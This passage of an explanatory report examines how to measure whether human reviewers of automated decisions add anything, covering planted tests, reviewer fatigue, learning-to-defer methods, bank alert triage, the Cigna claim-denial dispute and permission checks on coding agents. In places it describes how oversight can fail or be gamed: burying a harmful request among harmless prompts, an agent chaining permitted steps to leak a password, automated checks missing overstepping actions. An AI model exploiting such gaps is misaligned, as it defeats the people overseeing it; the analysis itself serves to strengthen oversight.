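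*Builder, Defender, Breaker* holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This is a fair conclusion after thousands of decisions, but not after a few. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in 50 decisions. A reviewer who wants to avoid suspicion can also override a decision occasionally.

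*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight either, and recommends reading individual cases as well as tracking the rate.

The rate becomes useful when someone checks the decisions behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. Experts can estimate both c and f by judging a random sample of agreements and another of overrides, without knowing which is which. The hospital studies of drug alerts assessed the alerts that doctors had overridden, but not always those they had accepted.

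### Giving two people the same item

When nobody knows the right answers, a manager can give the same alerts to two reviewers who don't see each other's decisions. If they disagree as often as two people guessing would, their decisions don't depend on the alerts.

The share of alerts on which two reviewers agree hardly separates good reviewers from random ones when most alerts end the same way. Two people who each escalate 7.5% of alerts at random agree on 86% of all alerts, because they both close most of them. Two of the invented bank's competent analysts agree on 89%, assuming that their mistakes are independent. A more revealing measure is the share of one person's escalated alerts that the other also escalated, which is 28% for the competent analysts and 7.5% for the random ones.

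Reviewers can agree on every alert even when their review is nominal. Wachovia's unit closed every alert in its backlog, so any two of its members would have agreed every time. Reviewers can raise their agreement score by adopting the same shortcut, and they will also agree if they all lack the same information.

Comparing a reviewer's opinions before and after seeing the machine's recommendation can show how far the reviewer follows the machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both recommend that reviewers record an opinion before they see the recommendation. The latter cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. If a reviewer's final decision always matches the machine's, even when the first opinion did not, the reviewer is adding nothing. Getting an independent first opinion is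 hard with alerts, because the alert itself reveals the machine's decision. To hide that decision, a manager would have to mix unflagged items into the queue.

### Planted tests

A *planted test* inserts known bad items into the review stream and counts how many the reviewers stop. Airports do this routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes software that projects stored images of guns, knives or bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener's response shows whether they noticed the threat. The software then gives them feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get because real threats are rare.

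A planted test measures the catch rate directly, so it avoids most of the problems with override rates, but it still needs a count of false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers by inserting 100 errors into 10 psychology papers, acknowledges that its method can't measure false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would have caught all 100 errors. Anthropic's planted-command experiment has the same limitation.

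*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) adds a control by showing its AI reviewers a clean version of each paper as well as three with planted errors. The errors range from subtle to blatant and are spread across the three copies so that none has an unrealistic number. A bank can get a rough control from its existing alerts. Almost all of them are harmless, so the share that analysts escalate (7.5% in the example) is an upper limit on their false-alarm rate, provided they escalate true alerts at least as often as harmless ones. Subtracting 7.5% from a catch rate of 70% gives an informativeness of at least 62.5 points, close to the true 65.

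The harder problem is making planted items realistic. Invented errors may not resemble natural ones, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* notes of its own. Reviewers may also learn to recognize a small stock of test items, or warn each other when one appears. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted some of its errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. A bank could similarly plant a file that lacks an explanation for a customer's cash. Planted tests can't cover kinds of crime that their designers haven't thought of.

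Testing also changes how reviewers search. Screeners who see projected weapons every day expect to find weapons and get regular feedback, so their catch rate on projected images is a poor estimate of what they would catch if the projections stopped. An airport can keep screeners alert by projecting threats often, but to measure how they perform without that help, it should project only a few and withhold feedback until later.

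Someone independent of the team should run the test and let each planted item travel as far as a real one would. If the analyst escalates an item but the senior reviewer never opens it, a test of the analyst alone would miss that failure. Someone also has to withdraw each item before it does any harm, for example before a fictional customer is entered in FinCEN's database or a dangerous prescription reaches a patient.

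### How many planted items are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted items. Their true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because another 100 items would have given a slightly different result. A standard formula for the 95% interval, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of items, and z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 100 it gives 0.789 ± 0.078, or about 71% to 87%.

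Reviewers can also get a perfect score on a small sample while missing a few percent of bad items overall. If they miss a share m of bad items, the chance that they catch 60 in a row is (1 − m)⁶⁰. For a miss rate of 5% that chance is 4.6%, so a run of 60 without a miss is still consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 5%. After n bad items without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 items.

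Detecting a change over time requires an even larger test. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted items in one quarter and 70 of 100 in the next, the 10-point drop has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it may be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, a manager needs about 290 planted items each quarter.

Twenty planted bad items are enough to detect fully nominal review. If reviewers stop 5% of harmless items and their decisions don't depend on whether an item is bad, they should stop about one of the 20. They would stop four or more only 1.6% of the time, while reviewers with a 70% catch rate would almost always stop at least four. At 20 minutes each, the 20 items take less than seven hours of reviewers' time.

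These calculations treat every planted item as a separate trial. If the bank's 10 analysts share 100 items, each sees about ten, which is too few to identify the weak analysts. If some analysts catch everything while others catch nothing, the uncertainty about the team's catch rate is larger than the formula gives.

### Looking below the threshold

Test cases planted in the alert queue can't show what the detector failed to flag. In a *below-threshold test*, people review a random sample of items just under the alert threshold as if they were alerts. At U.S. Bank, 17 of 47 such items (36%) led to a suspicious activity report. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 24% to 50%, so even that small sample showed that the threshold was too high.

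The better the detector, the larger the sample a bank needs to check for misses. Just below the invented bank's threshold, about one account-month in 190 is criminal. The bank would have to sample about 570 to have a 95% chance of including even one, and it could conclude very little from finding none in 47. Among all the account-months the detector didn't flag, about one in 9,900 is criminal, which is why banks rarely try to measure a detector's misses by sampling from everything it didn't flag.

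The result also depends on the reviewers, because if they close everything, they will find nothing below the threshold and the bank may conclude that its threshold is right. Mixing the sampled items into the ordinary queue, along with some planted ones, guards against this. A bank can still get a reassuring result by sampling only its safest rules, and it can stop testing when it dislikes the results, as U.S. Bank did.

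### The 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The best-known accusation of nominal review is based on time per item. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal company documents, that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 decisions took about 100 hours.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which the company considers the test or treatment necessary. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." A former executive who helped create the system said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

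Cigna called the story "riddled with factual errors". In its public reply, it describes PxDx as simple sorting software for about 50 low-cost procedures, used only after treatment. The system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and doctors can appeal a denied claim or resubmit it with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its medical directors review the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, in the trade publication RACmonitor, questions whether a denied vitamin D test was a good main example for ProPublica to use, but accepts that insurers deny claims they should pay.

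The review was informative if doctors refused to sign wrongful denials more often than justified ones, and none of these figures measures that. The 94% describes what the software did before any doctor was involved. The 1.2 seconds, if accurate, is too short to read a medical file, but it may be an average over batches.

Appeals don't settle the question either. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials customers appealed were overturned. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures applied to PxDx claims, Cigna would have reversed 4% of all these denials, and nobody would know how many of the 95% that weren't appealed were wrong. Some reversals may also reflect information the doctor never had.

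Cigna's defence leaves open whether its doctors' review added anything. If matching two codes is enough to decide a claim, a doctor who sees the same codes has nothing to add to the software, but if the decision needs medical judgment, the doctor needs the file and time to read it. Cigna could have tested which was true by planting in the batches 20 claims that failed the code check but deserved payment on the information the doctors had, then counting how many the doctors refused to deny.

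Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let others proceed, including one for breach of the duties US law places on those who run employee benefit plans. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge rejected the reading that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". As Courthouse News explains, a judge at this stage decides only whether the claims are plausible, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

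The case is still far from trial. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 removed one plaintiff and left two. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask the court by October 29, 2026 to let them represent a larger class of patients, and Cigna would respond by January 11, 2027.

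### What European and British law require

European data protection law has a test for nominal review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, token human review doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

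Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever applies this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In both systems, a company that relies on nominal review may have to meet the rules for automated decisions, such as giving people a way to contest them.

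Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The rule does not apply yet. According to Cooley, an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products.

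*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets the GDPR as requiring a human to be present in the decision and the AI Act as requiring oversight to be effective. This understates the GDPR, given the guidance on token gestures, but the paper usefully points out that having to click "approve" for every decision doesn't make someone an overseer, and that a person who monitors the system and steps in occasionally may provide better oversight.

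Neither law sets a minimum catch rate or a method for measuring it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) comes closest to an outcome test when it defines effective oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". A company could pass a check of authority and training even if its reviewers were no better than chance at telling good items from bad, because a reviewer with full authority to reject an item may still be unable to recognize a bad one.

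### When oversight rules protect the system

The policy scholar Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. The rules then legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

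The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued in 2019 that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, and so protect the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand. Mitchell and colleagues see a similar transfer of blame in AI products, whose makers tell users to check the output but give them almost none of the means to do so.

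The evidence against human oversight is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites tasks in which people working with a system did better when they chose from a small set of answers it proposed. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, participants refused 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the others, an informativeness (the difference between the two rates) of 54 percentage points. These results count against a general claim that people can't oversee machines, but an agency that has never tested its own reviewers can't use them to tell whether its review works.

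Others would keep the requirement but make it harder to satisfy only on paper. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, and whether they have changed outcomes. Green makes a similar demand for evidence, with the main difference that he wants it before an agency adopts the system, when the agency can still decide against it. Agencies would probably need to test reviewers both before and after adoption, since reviewers who do well in a trial may do worse after a year of mostly harmless items.

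A third view is that nominal review doesn't matter if the machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito replies that where errors are severe, the number of failures matters more than the rate. If a system halves the error rate but triples the number of decisions, failures rise by 50%. That argument supports limiting the system's use, but not keeping a reviewer who catches nothing.

Besides improving accuracy, reviewers can give the public someone who must answer for a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition for this called "tracing", which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds doesn't meet that condition, but the executives who designed the process might.

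## How many cases to send to a person

If each item a reviewer reads makes them slightly less careful with the next, sending a harmless item for review can cause them to miss a dangerous one. If reviewers stayed equally good however much they read, having them read more items would always help catch bad ones, and the only drawback would be the time it takes.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simple model of this for people who approve AI agents' actions. A guard (software that scores each action for risk) lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a person. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance that they stop a dangerous action that reaches them. It depends on ℓ, the action's place in the reviewer's queue:

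r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with capacity C catches every dangerous action in the first C items. Each item after that lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches 60% of dangerous actions at item 45 and 20% from item 65 onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and 20 of them, evenly spread, are dangerous. If the guard escalates all 100, this reviewer stops about 11 of the 20. If the guard escalates only 50 actions, including 18 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops about 16. Two dangerous actions run without review, but the reviewer is much more alert for the other 18.

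This works only if the guard can tell which actions matter. If it escalated 50 actions at random, about 10 dangerous ones would reach the reviewer, who would stop about nine. That is fewer than when the guard escalated everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different assumed model of fatigue, in which each prompt makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one. In that model, asking less often helped only if the remaining prompts concerned the actions that mattered.

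The formula also measures the harm from a needless prompt. A harmless action at the front of a long queue pushes every later action back one place, and the total attention lost across those actions equals 80% of one careful review. If a fifth of the later actions are dangerous, about six needless prompts at the start let one more dangerous action through. Someone could exploit this by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

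### What the model gives for 125 actions

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. Of these, 42 were safe, 52 needed a person's approval and 31 needed to be blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions, counted as dangerous. The table shows how many of those 83 got through, either because the guard let them run or the tired reviewer approved them.

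| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every reviewer capacity, escalating all actions is worse than escalating about 64% of them. That is still 80 of the 125 actions, more than three times what a reviewer with a capacity of 25 can handle well. The best share is this high because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, and even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of those, while the guard stops none of the ones it lets run. The best share would be much lower for an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless, so 64% is not a suitable general target.

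Most of the dangerous actions that get through do so because of the reviewer, though Turan blames the guard's weakness on hard cases. If a perfect guard escalated exactly the 83 dangerous actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 37% would still get through, because the reviewer would be tired for most of them.

No human reviewers took part, and the formula stands in for the person approving actions. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. As a check, a language model also labelled the actions in three roles, calling 87 safe in its "pragmatic" role and 45 in its "cautious" role. The majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. Approving any dangerous action also counts as a failure in the results, although a careful person might rightly approve some of the 52 that only needed permission.

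Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. A model that assumes reviewers get sharply worse with every item will show that too many items do harm, whether or not real reviewers get worse that quickly.

### How quickly real reviewers get worse

Real reviewers' catch rates start well below 100% and decline at very different speeds. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study in which radiologists' catch rate fell from 78% to 66% over the course of 100 mammogram readings. In Turan's model, the catch rate of a reviewer with a capacity of 25 falls from 100% to 20% over the same number of items. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts.

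The table applies each of these patterns to the example of 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous. It assumes that the radiologists' decline was steady and that the testers' catch rate dropped all at once after 50 prompts.

| Reviewer | Stopped if the guard escalates all 100 | Stopped if it escalates 50, including 18 dangerous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed curve, capacity of 25 | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Radiologists | 14.4 | 13.5 |
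| Coding testers | 2.2 | 3.1 |

With reviewers like the radiologists, escalating everything is safer, because reviewing fewer cases would not improve their attention enough to make up for the two dangerous actions that the guard lets through. With reviewers like the testers, escalating less is safer, but they miss most of the dangerous actions either way. A company therefore has to measure its own reviewers before it can tell whether fewer escalations would make it safer.

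Turan describes the model as optimistic, because real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. But after about 40 items, the radiologists did better than the model's reviewer, so the model can also be too pessimistic.

Tired reviewers sometimes flag more harmless cases. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose false-alarm rate on mammograms rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. At a bank, a change like that would send thousands more harmless cases to the senior reviewers. The model leaves out this effect because its reviewer's only mistake is to approve something dangerous.

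A daily limit helps reviewers who are tired, because they recover overnight, but it may do little for those who have learned to expect harmless items. Yu and colleagues found that the more a code reviewer's approval rate rose, the more their comments tended to fall (a correlation of −0.56). These changes built up over many reviews in seven months of data, so tiredness within a single session is unlikely to explain them. For reviewers who have come to expect harmless items, the share of bad items in the queue may matter more than its length.

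Too many prompts can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. In the incident reports collected for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### Algorithms that choose between machine and person

In computer science, *learning to defer* means training a system both to decide cases and to recognize when it should leave a case to an expert. The standard version tries to minimize the total number of errors, whether the machine or the expert makes them. The best rule is then to defer a case when

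P(expert is right) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right),

where both probabilities are for that particular case. If the machine is 60% sure of its answer but the expert gets only 55% of similar cases right, the machine should decide. Its uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask a person.

The standard version assumes that the expert is always available and never tires, and that all errors are equally bad. The last assumption fits alert review poorly, because a machine could avoid most errors by closing every alert, including the real ones.

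*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumptions about cost and availability. Its method, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate the chance that a case is fraudulent and another to estimate each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. The second model can learn from ordinary records in which only one analyst judged each case, whereas most earlier methods needed every analyst's opinion on every case.

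The researchers, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. It lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat an existing learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios, and in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. In one scenario, where a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest applicant, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.4 units with DeCCaF, 4.0 with random assignment and 4.6 when the machine decided every case.

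DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst gets but doesn't account for the analyst tiring over the day. FALCON, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, does. It assumes that a person's accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls with each case they judge. Through trial and error in simulation, it learns a policy that makes the team as accurate as possible while keeping the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit. Sending the person a case now makes them less accurate later, so the policy has to reserve them for the cases where they help most.

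On four sets of images, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, averaged over different divisions of work between machine and person. On one of those sets, its lead was 5 points when the simulated people tired quickly and 0.8 when they hardly tired, as one would expect if the advantage came from allowing for fatigue. But the simulation used the same kind of fatigue curve that FALCON assumes, treated every case as equally tiring, and included no recovery during a session.

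Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy changes over time, instead of assuming a curve in advance, and accounts for whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it partly on real answers from three people who had labelled everyday photographs, 200 answers each. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher than with standard learning to defer, though the last gain could be due to chance.

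Both FALCON and this system are designed for overall accuracy, so they would need different goals to help find rare crimes. A bank would also struggle to train any of these systems, because they learn from cases with known answers, and banks seldom find out whether an alert they closed was true. If a bank used its senior reviewers' decisions as the answers, the system would learn to send cases to the analysts who agreed with those reviewers most often.

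### Reading only the top of the list

A simpler rule is to rank items by risk and have reviewers read only as many as they can judge properly. The 10 analysts at the invented bank lost little this way because their detector ranked accounts well. Ranking also raises the share of true alerts in the queue, which should make analysts less likely to dismiss everything.

The rule misses every true case below the cutoff, and that can be nearly all of them. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, call investigators' capacity the binding constraint on a monitoring system. They tested detectors on synthetic data in which about 0.1% of transactions involved laundering. One detector, with a threshold set so that about 90% of its alerts would be true, raised 72 alerts on 1.43 million transactions, and 64 of them were true. But the data should have contained about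 1,400 laundering transactions, so the detector missed more than 95% of them.

Under a fixed budget, the bank also reads the same number of alerts even if criminal activity doubles, so the cutoff rises, as happened under U.S. Bank's monthly quota. The bank can justify a budget only if it keeps testing below the cutoff and adds staff when those tests find too much suspicious activity.

The rule needs some changes for an AI agent. A bank can rank a month's alerts before anyone reads them, but an agent proposes actions one at a time, and each must run or wait. The guard therefore needs a threshold set in advance, and it may use up the day's reviews before the most dangerous action arrives. The ranking should also reflect how much harm an action could do, not just how likely it is to be wrong. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone.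 A guard could use the same information to let more of the reversible actions run without review and save the user's attention for the rest.

### One plan instead of many steps

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to group them. A user can approve one plan that covers 40 commands instead of approving each command. Users are also much more willing to reject a plan than a single action, as the Claude Code figures showed.

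Grouping approval prompts can reveal dangers that aren't visible in any single prompt. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a password, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Someone who sees only one step at a time might approve all three. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier steps and shows what the steps would do together.

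In exchange, the user gives up control over details. A plan to "clean up the database" doesn't specify which rows the agent will delete, and the agent may depart from the plan when something unexpected happens. One careless approval covers 40 actions instead of one. To limit this risk, the software running the agent could compare each action with the approved plan and ask for approval again when they don't match, but somebody has to define what counts as a match.

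Grouping can also hide work instead of reducing it, as it did with Wachovia's bundled alerts. Similarly, a user who approves a 200-step plan in the time it takes to read 10 steps has left most of the plan unreviewed.

### Random samples of items nobody flagged

If people are sent only the riskiest items, they don't see the rest. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items can show what the guard or detector misses, including problems its designers never thought of. Unlike a test of items just below the threshold, a random sample also covers items with low scores.

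Samples can also show how well the reviewers are doing. Mou and colleagues note that a system can't detect when an expert has recovered if it rarely sends them anything, and suggest occasionally sending the expert a case to check. Alves and colleagues recommend giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases for fairness. If the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise, and a manager may mistake them for one of the weakest.

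Random sampling takes time that reviewers could have spent on riskier items, and finding rare crimes this way takes a lot of it. At the invented bank, where only one unflagged account-month in 9,900 is criminal, an analyst who read only random samples of unflagged account-months would find about one criminal every three years. Sampling works much better for common errors. If an AI system made a mistake in 4% of its decisions, a random sample of 100 decisions would contain about four mistakes.

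### Looser review as a record builds

Reviewers can also check everything at first and check less as the system proves itself. Utah is trying this with an AI system from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
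2. Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes by itself and physicians review its decisions afterwards.
3. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), physicians do the second-stage reviews daily, and the pilot runs until October 5, 2027. The system serves only adults, doesn't treat severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. These limits matter as much as the review schedule because they keep the harm from a wrong prescription small while physicians are still learning how often the system makes one.

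The early stages can reveal common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients experienced it. The physicians would then move to weekly samples, which would probably miss the error too. Review after the fact also can't stop a bad prescription from reaching the patient. Reviewing afterward may be acceptable for an acne cream, but an AI agent's command to delete a company's only copy of its records needs review before it runs.

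A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence if the physicians weren't really judging the decisions. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. The Utah Department of Commerce sets targets for agreement in a separate pilot run by the company Legion, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. To pass, the system needs physicians to agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The system would pass most easily if physicians approved everything without reading it, because agreement would then be perfect. Utah could check for this with planted test cases.

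A system's record is also evidence only about the kinds of cases that produced it. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes another Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, in which a physician has to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and about 10% at random afterwards. A good record with blood pressure drugs therefore doesn't reduce the review of asthma drug renewals. The same reasoning applies when a company replaces the underlying model. If the old model's record is carried over to the new one, physicians will check the new model's decisions only occasionally at the time when they know least about its mistakes.

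## What changes when a model does the first review

A common remedy for overloaded reviewers is to have a model read the alerts first and pass on only those that seem to need a person. The same idea is central to *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. A model doesn't get tired or bored, but if it wrongly dismisses an alert, no later reviewer sees it.

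### Screening alerts at a bank

Criminals often move stolen money through the accounts of "money mules", people who receive it and quickly send it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC replaced fixed rules for finding mules with a statistical model. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. A language model then turns the ten factors that most influenced a customer's score into a short explanation for the analyst.

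Under the rules, the bank had 211 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 61% of them as mules. With the new system, it had 302 alerts a month, and analysts confirmed 89%. Confirmed mules therefore rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

This is a large improvement, but it comes from one month at one bank, with three analysts and no comparison group. The yield also depends on the analysts' decisions, which they made after seeing the explanation. An analyst who confirmed every alert would produce a yield of 100%. When nearly nine in ten alerts are true, the main risk is that analysts will confirm alerts out of habit, which would harm innocent customers. OCBC could test for this by adding customers it knows to be innocent to the queue.

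About one mule in five scores below the alert threshold. That estimate covers only reviewed cases, so it leaves out mules that no rule flagged and no analyst noticed. The bank accepts these misses because a lower threshold would produce more alerts than its analysts could handle. U.S. Bank reasoned the same way, and it learned how much it was missing only from its below-threshold tests.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, gave a language model more of the analyst's job. The model reads an alert along with retrieved evidence, such as the customer's profile, the transactions and the bank's policies, and recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating it. It must cite evidence for each claim, and software rejects citations to documents that don't exist. Another check changes or removes a key fact to see whether the recommendation changes as it should. The table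 converts the results into outcomes per 100 truly suspicious alerts.

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated with them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | 355 |
| Language model without retrieved evidence | 60 | 134 |
| Machine learning on the transaction network | 71 | 83 |
| Language model with evidence and checks | 75 | 67 |

The language model did worse than ordinary machine learning until it had the evidence. Without the evidence, 38% of its citations were invalid, compared with 2% in the full system. Even in the full system, the explanation failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of the tests that removed a key piece of evidence. An analyst therefore can't assume that a fluent explanation gives the real basis for the recommendation.

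The researchers knew which alerts were suspicious because the alerts were synthetic, but simulated laundering follows patterns that somebody chose or fitted to past data. The study also included no analysts. If a bank let such a model close alerts by itself, the 25 of every 100 suspicious alerts that it doesn't escalate might never reach a person. At the invented bank, the detector and analysts together catch 56% of criminal account-months. If this model screened alerts before the analysts saw them, the analysts would have to catch 93% of the true alerts they received, up from 70%, to keep the total at 56%. They would have far more time for each alert, but nobody has shown that time alone would raise their catch rate that much.

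### More reports for the same readers

Banks can also use AI to write suspicious activity reports (SARs). Butler expects this to increase filings sharply over the next two to four years, because a small team that now completes a handful of cases a week could complete dozens. Jim Richards, who used to run anti-money-laundering work at Wells Fargo, told Butler to expect "more SARs filed and not necessarily better and fewer SARs filed".

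Ten institutions file nearly half of all reports, so their decisions could change the total. If those ten doubled their filings and nobody else filed more, FinCEN would receive about 7 million reports a year instead of 4.8 million. Government investigators would then be overloaded instead of the bank's analysts.

Takáts's model shows why cheaper reports could be less informative. In the earlier example, a report costs $100, and the bank has reason to report only suspicious transactions if the fine is at most $672,000. If AI cuts the cost to $10, that limit falls to $67,200. A bank facing a $100,000 fine would then switch from reporting selectively to reporting everything.

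Better judgment has the opposite effect. If the software also made the bank's signal right 97% of the time instead of 90%, the limit would rise to about $850,000, because the bank would have much less reason to fear the transactions it didn't report. In the model, the bank floods the government with useless reports if AI only makes them cheaper to write, but not if AI also makes the bank much better at recognizing crime. Butler's forecast is about which of these will come first, and we can't yet tell from the filing figures whether it is right.

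### How an automated check decides

By November 12, 2026, Claude Code's auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes the automated check it launched in March as a series of steps:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do actions covered by a narrow rule the user has written. The software ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.
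2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
3. A model answers yes or no to whether each remaining action should be blocked, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The quick answer in step 3 would by itself block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning in step 4 reduces that to 0.4%. But step 4 also raises the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%, because it can only release actions that step 3 blocked, and it releases some bad ones. If a person took over step 4, they would get about 85 prompts for every 1,000 harmless actions, which would bring back much of the problem that auto mode is meant to solve.

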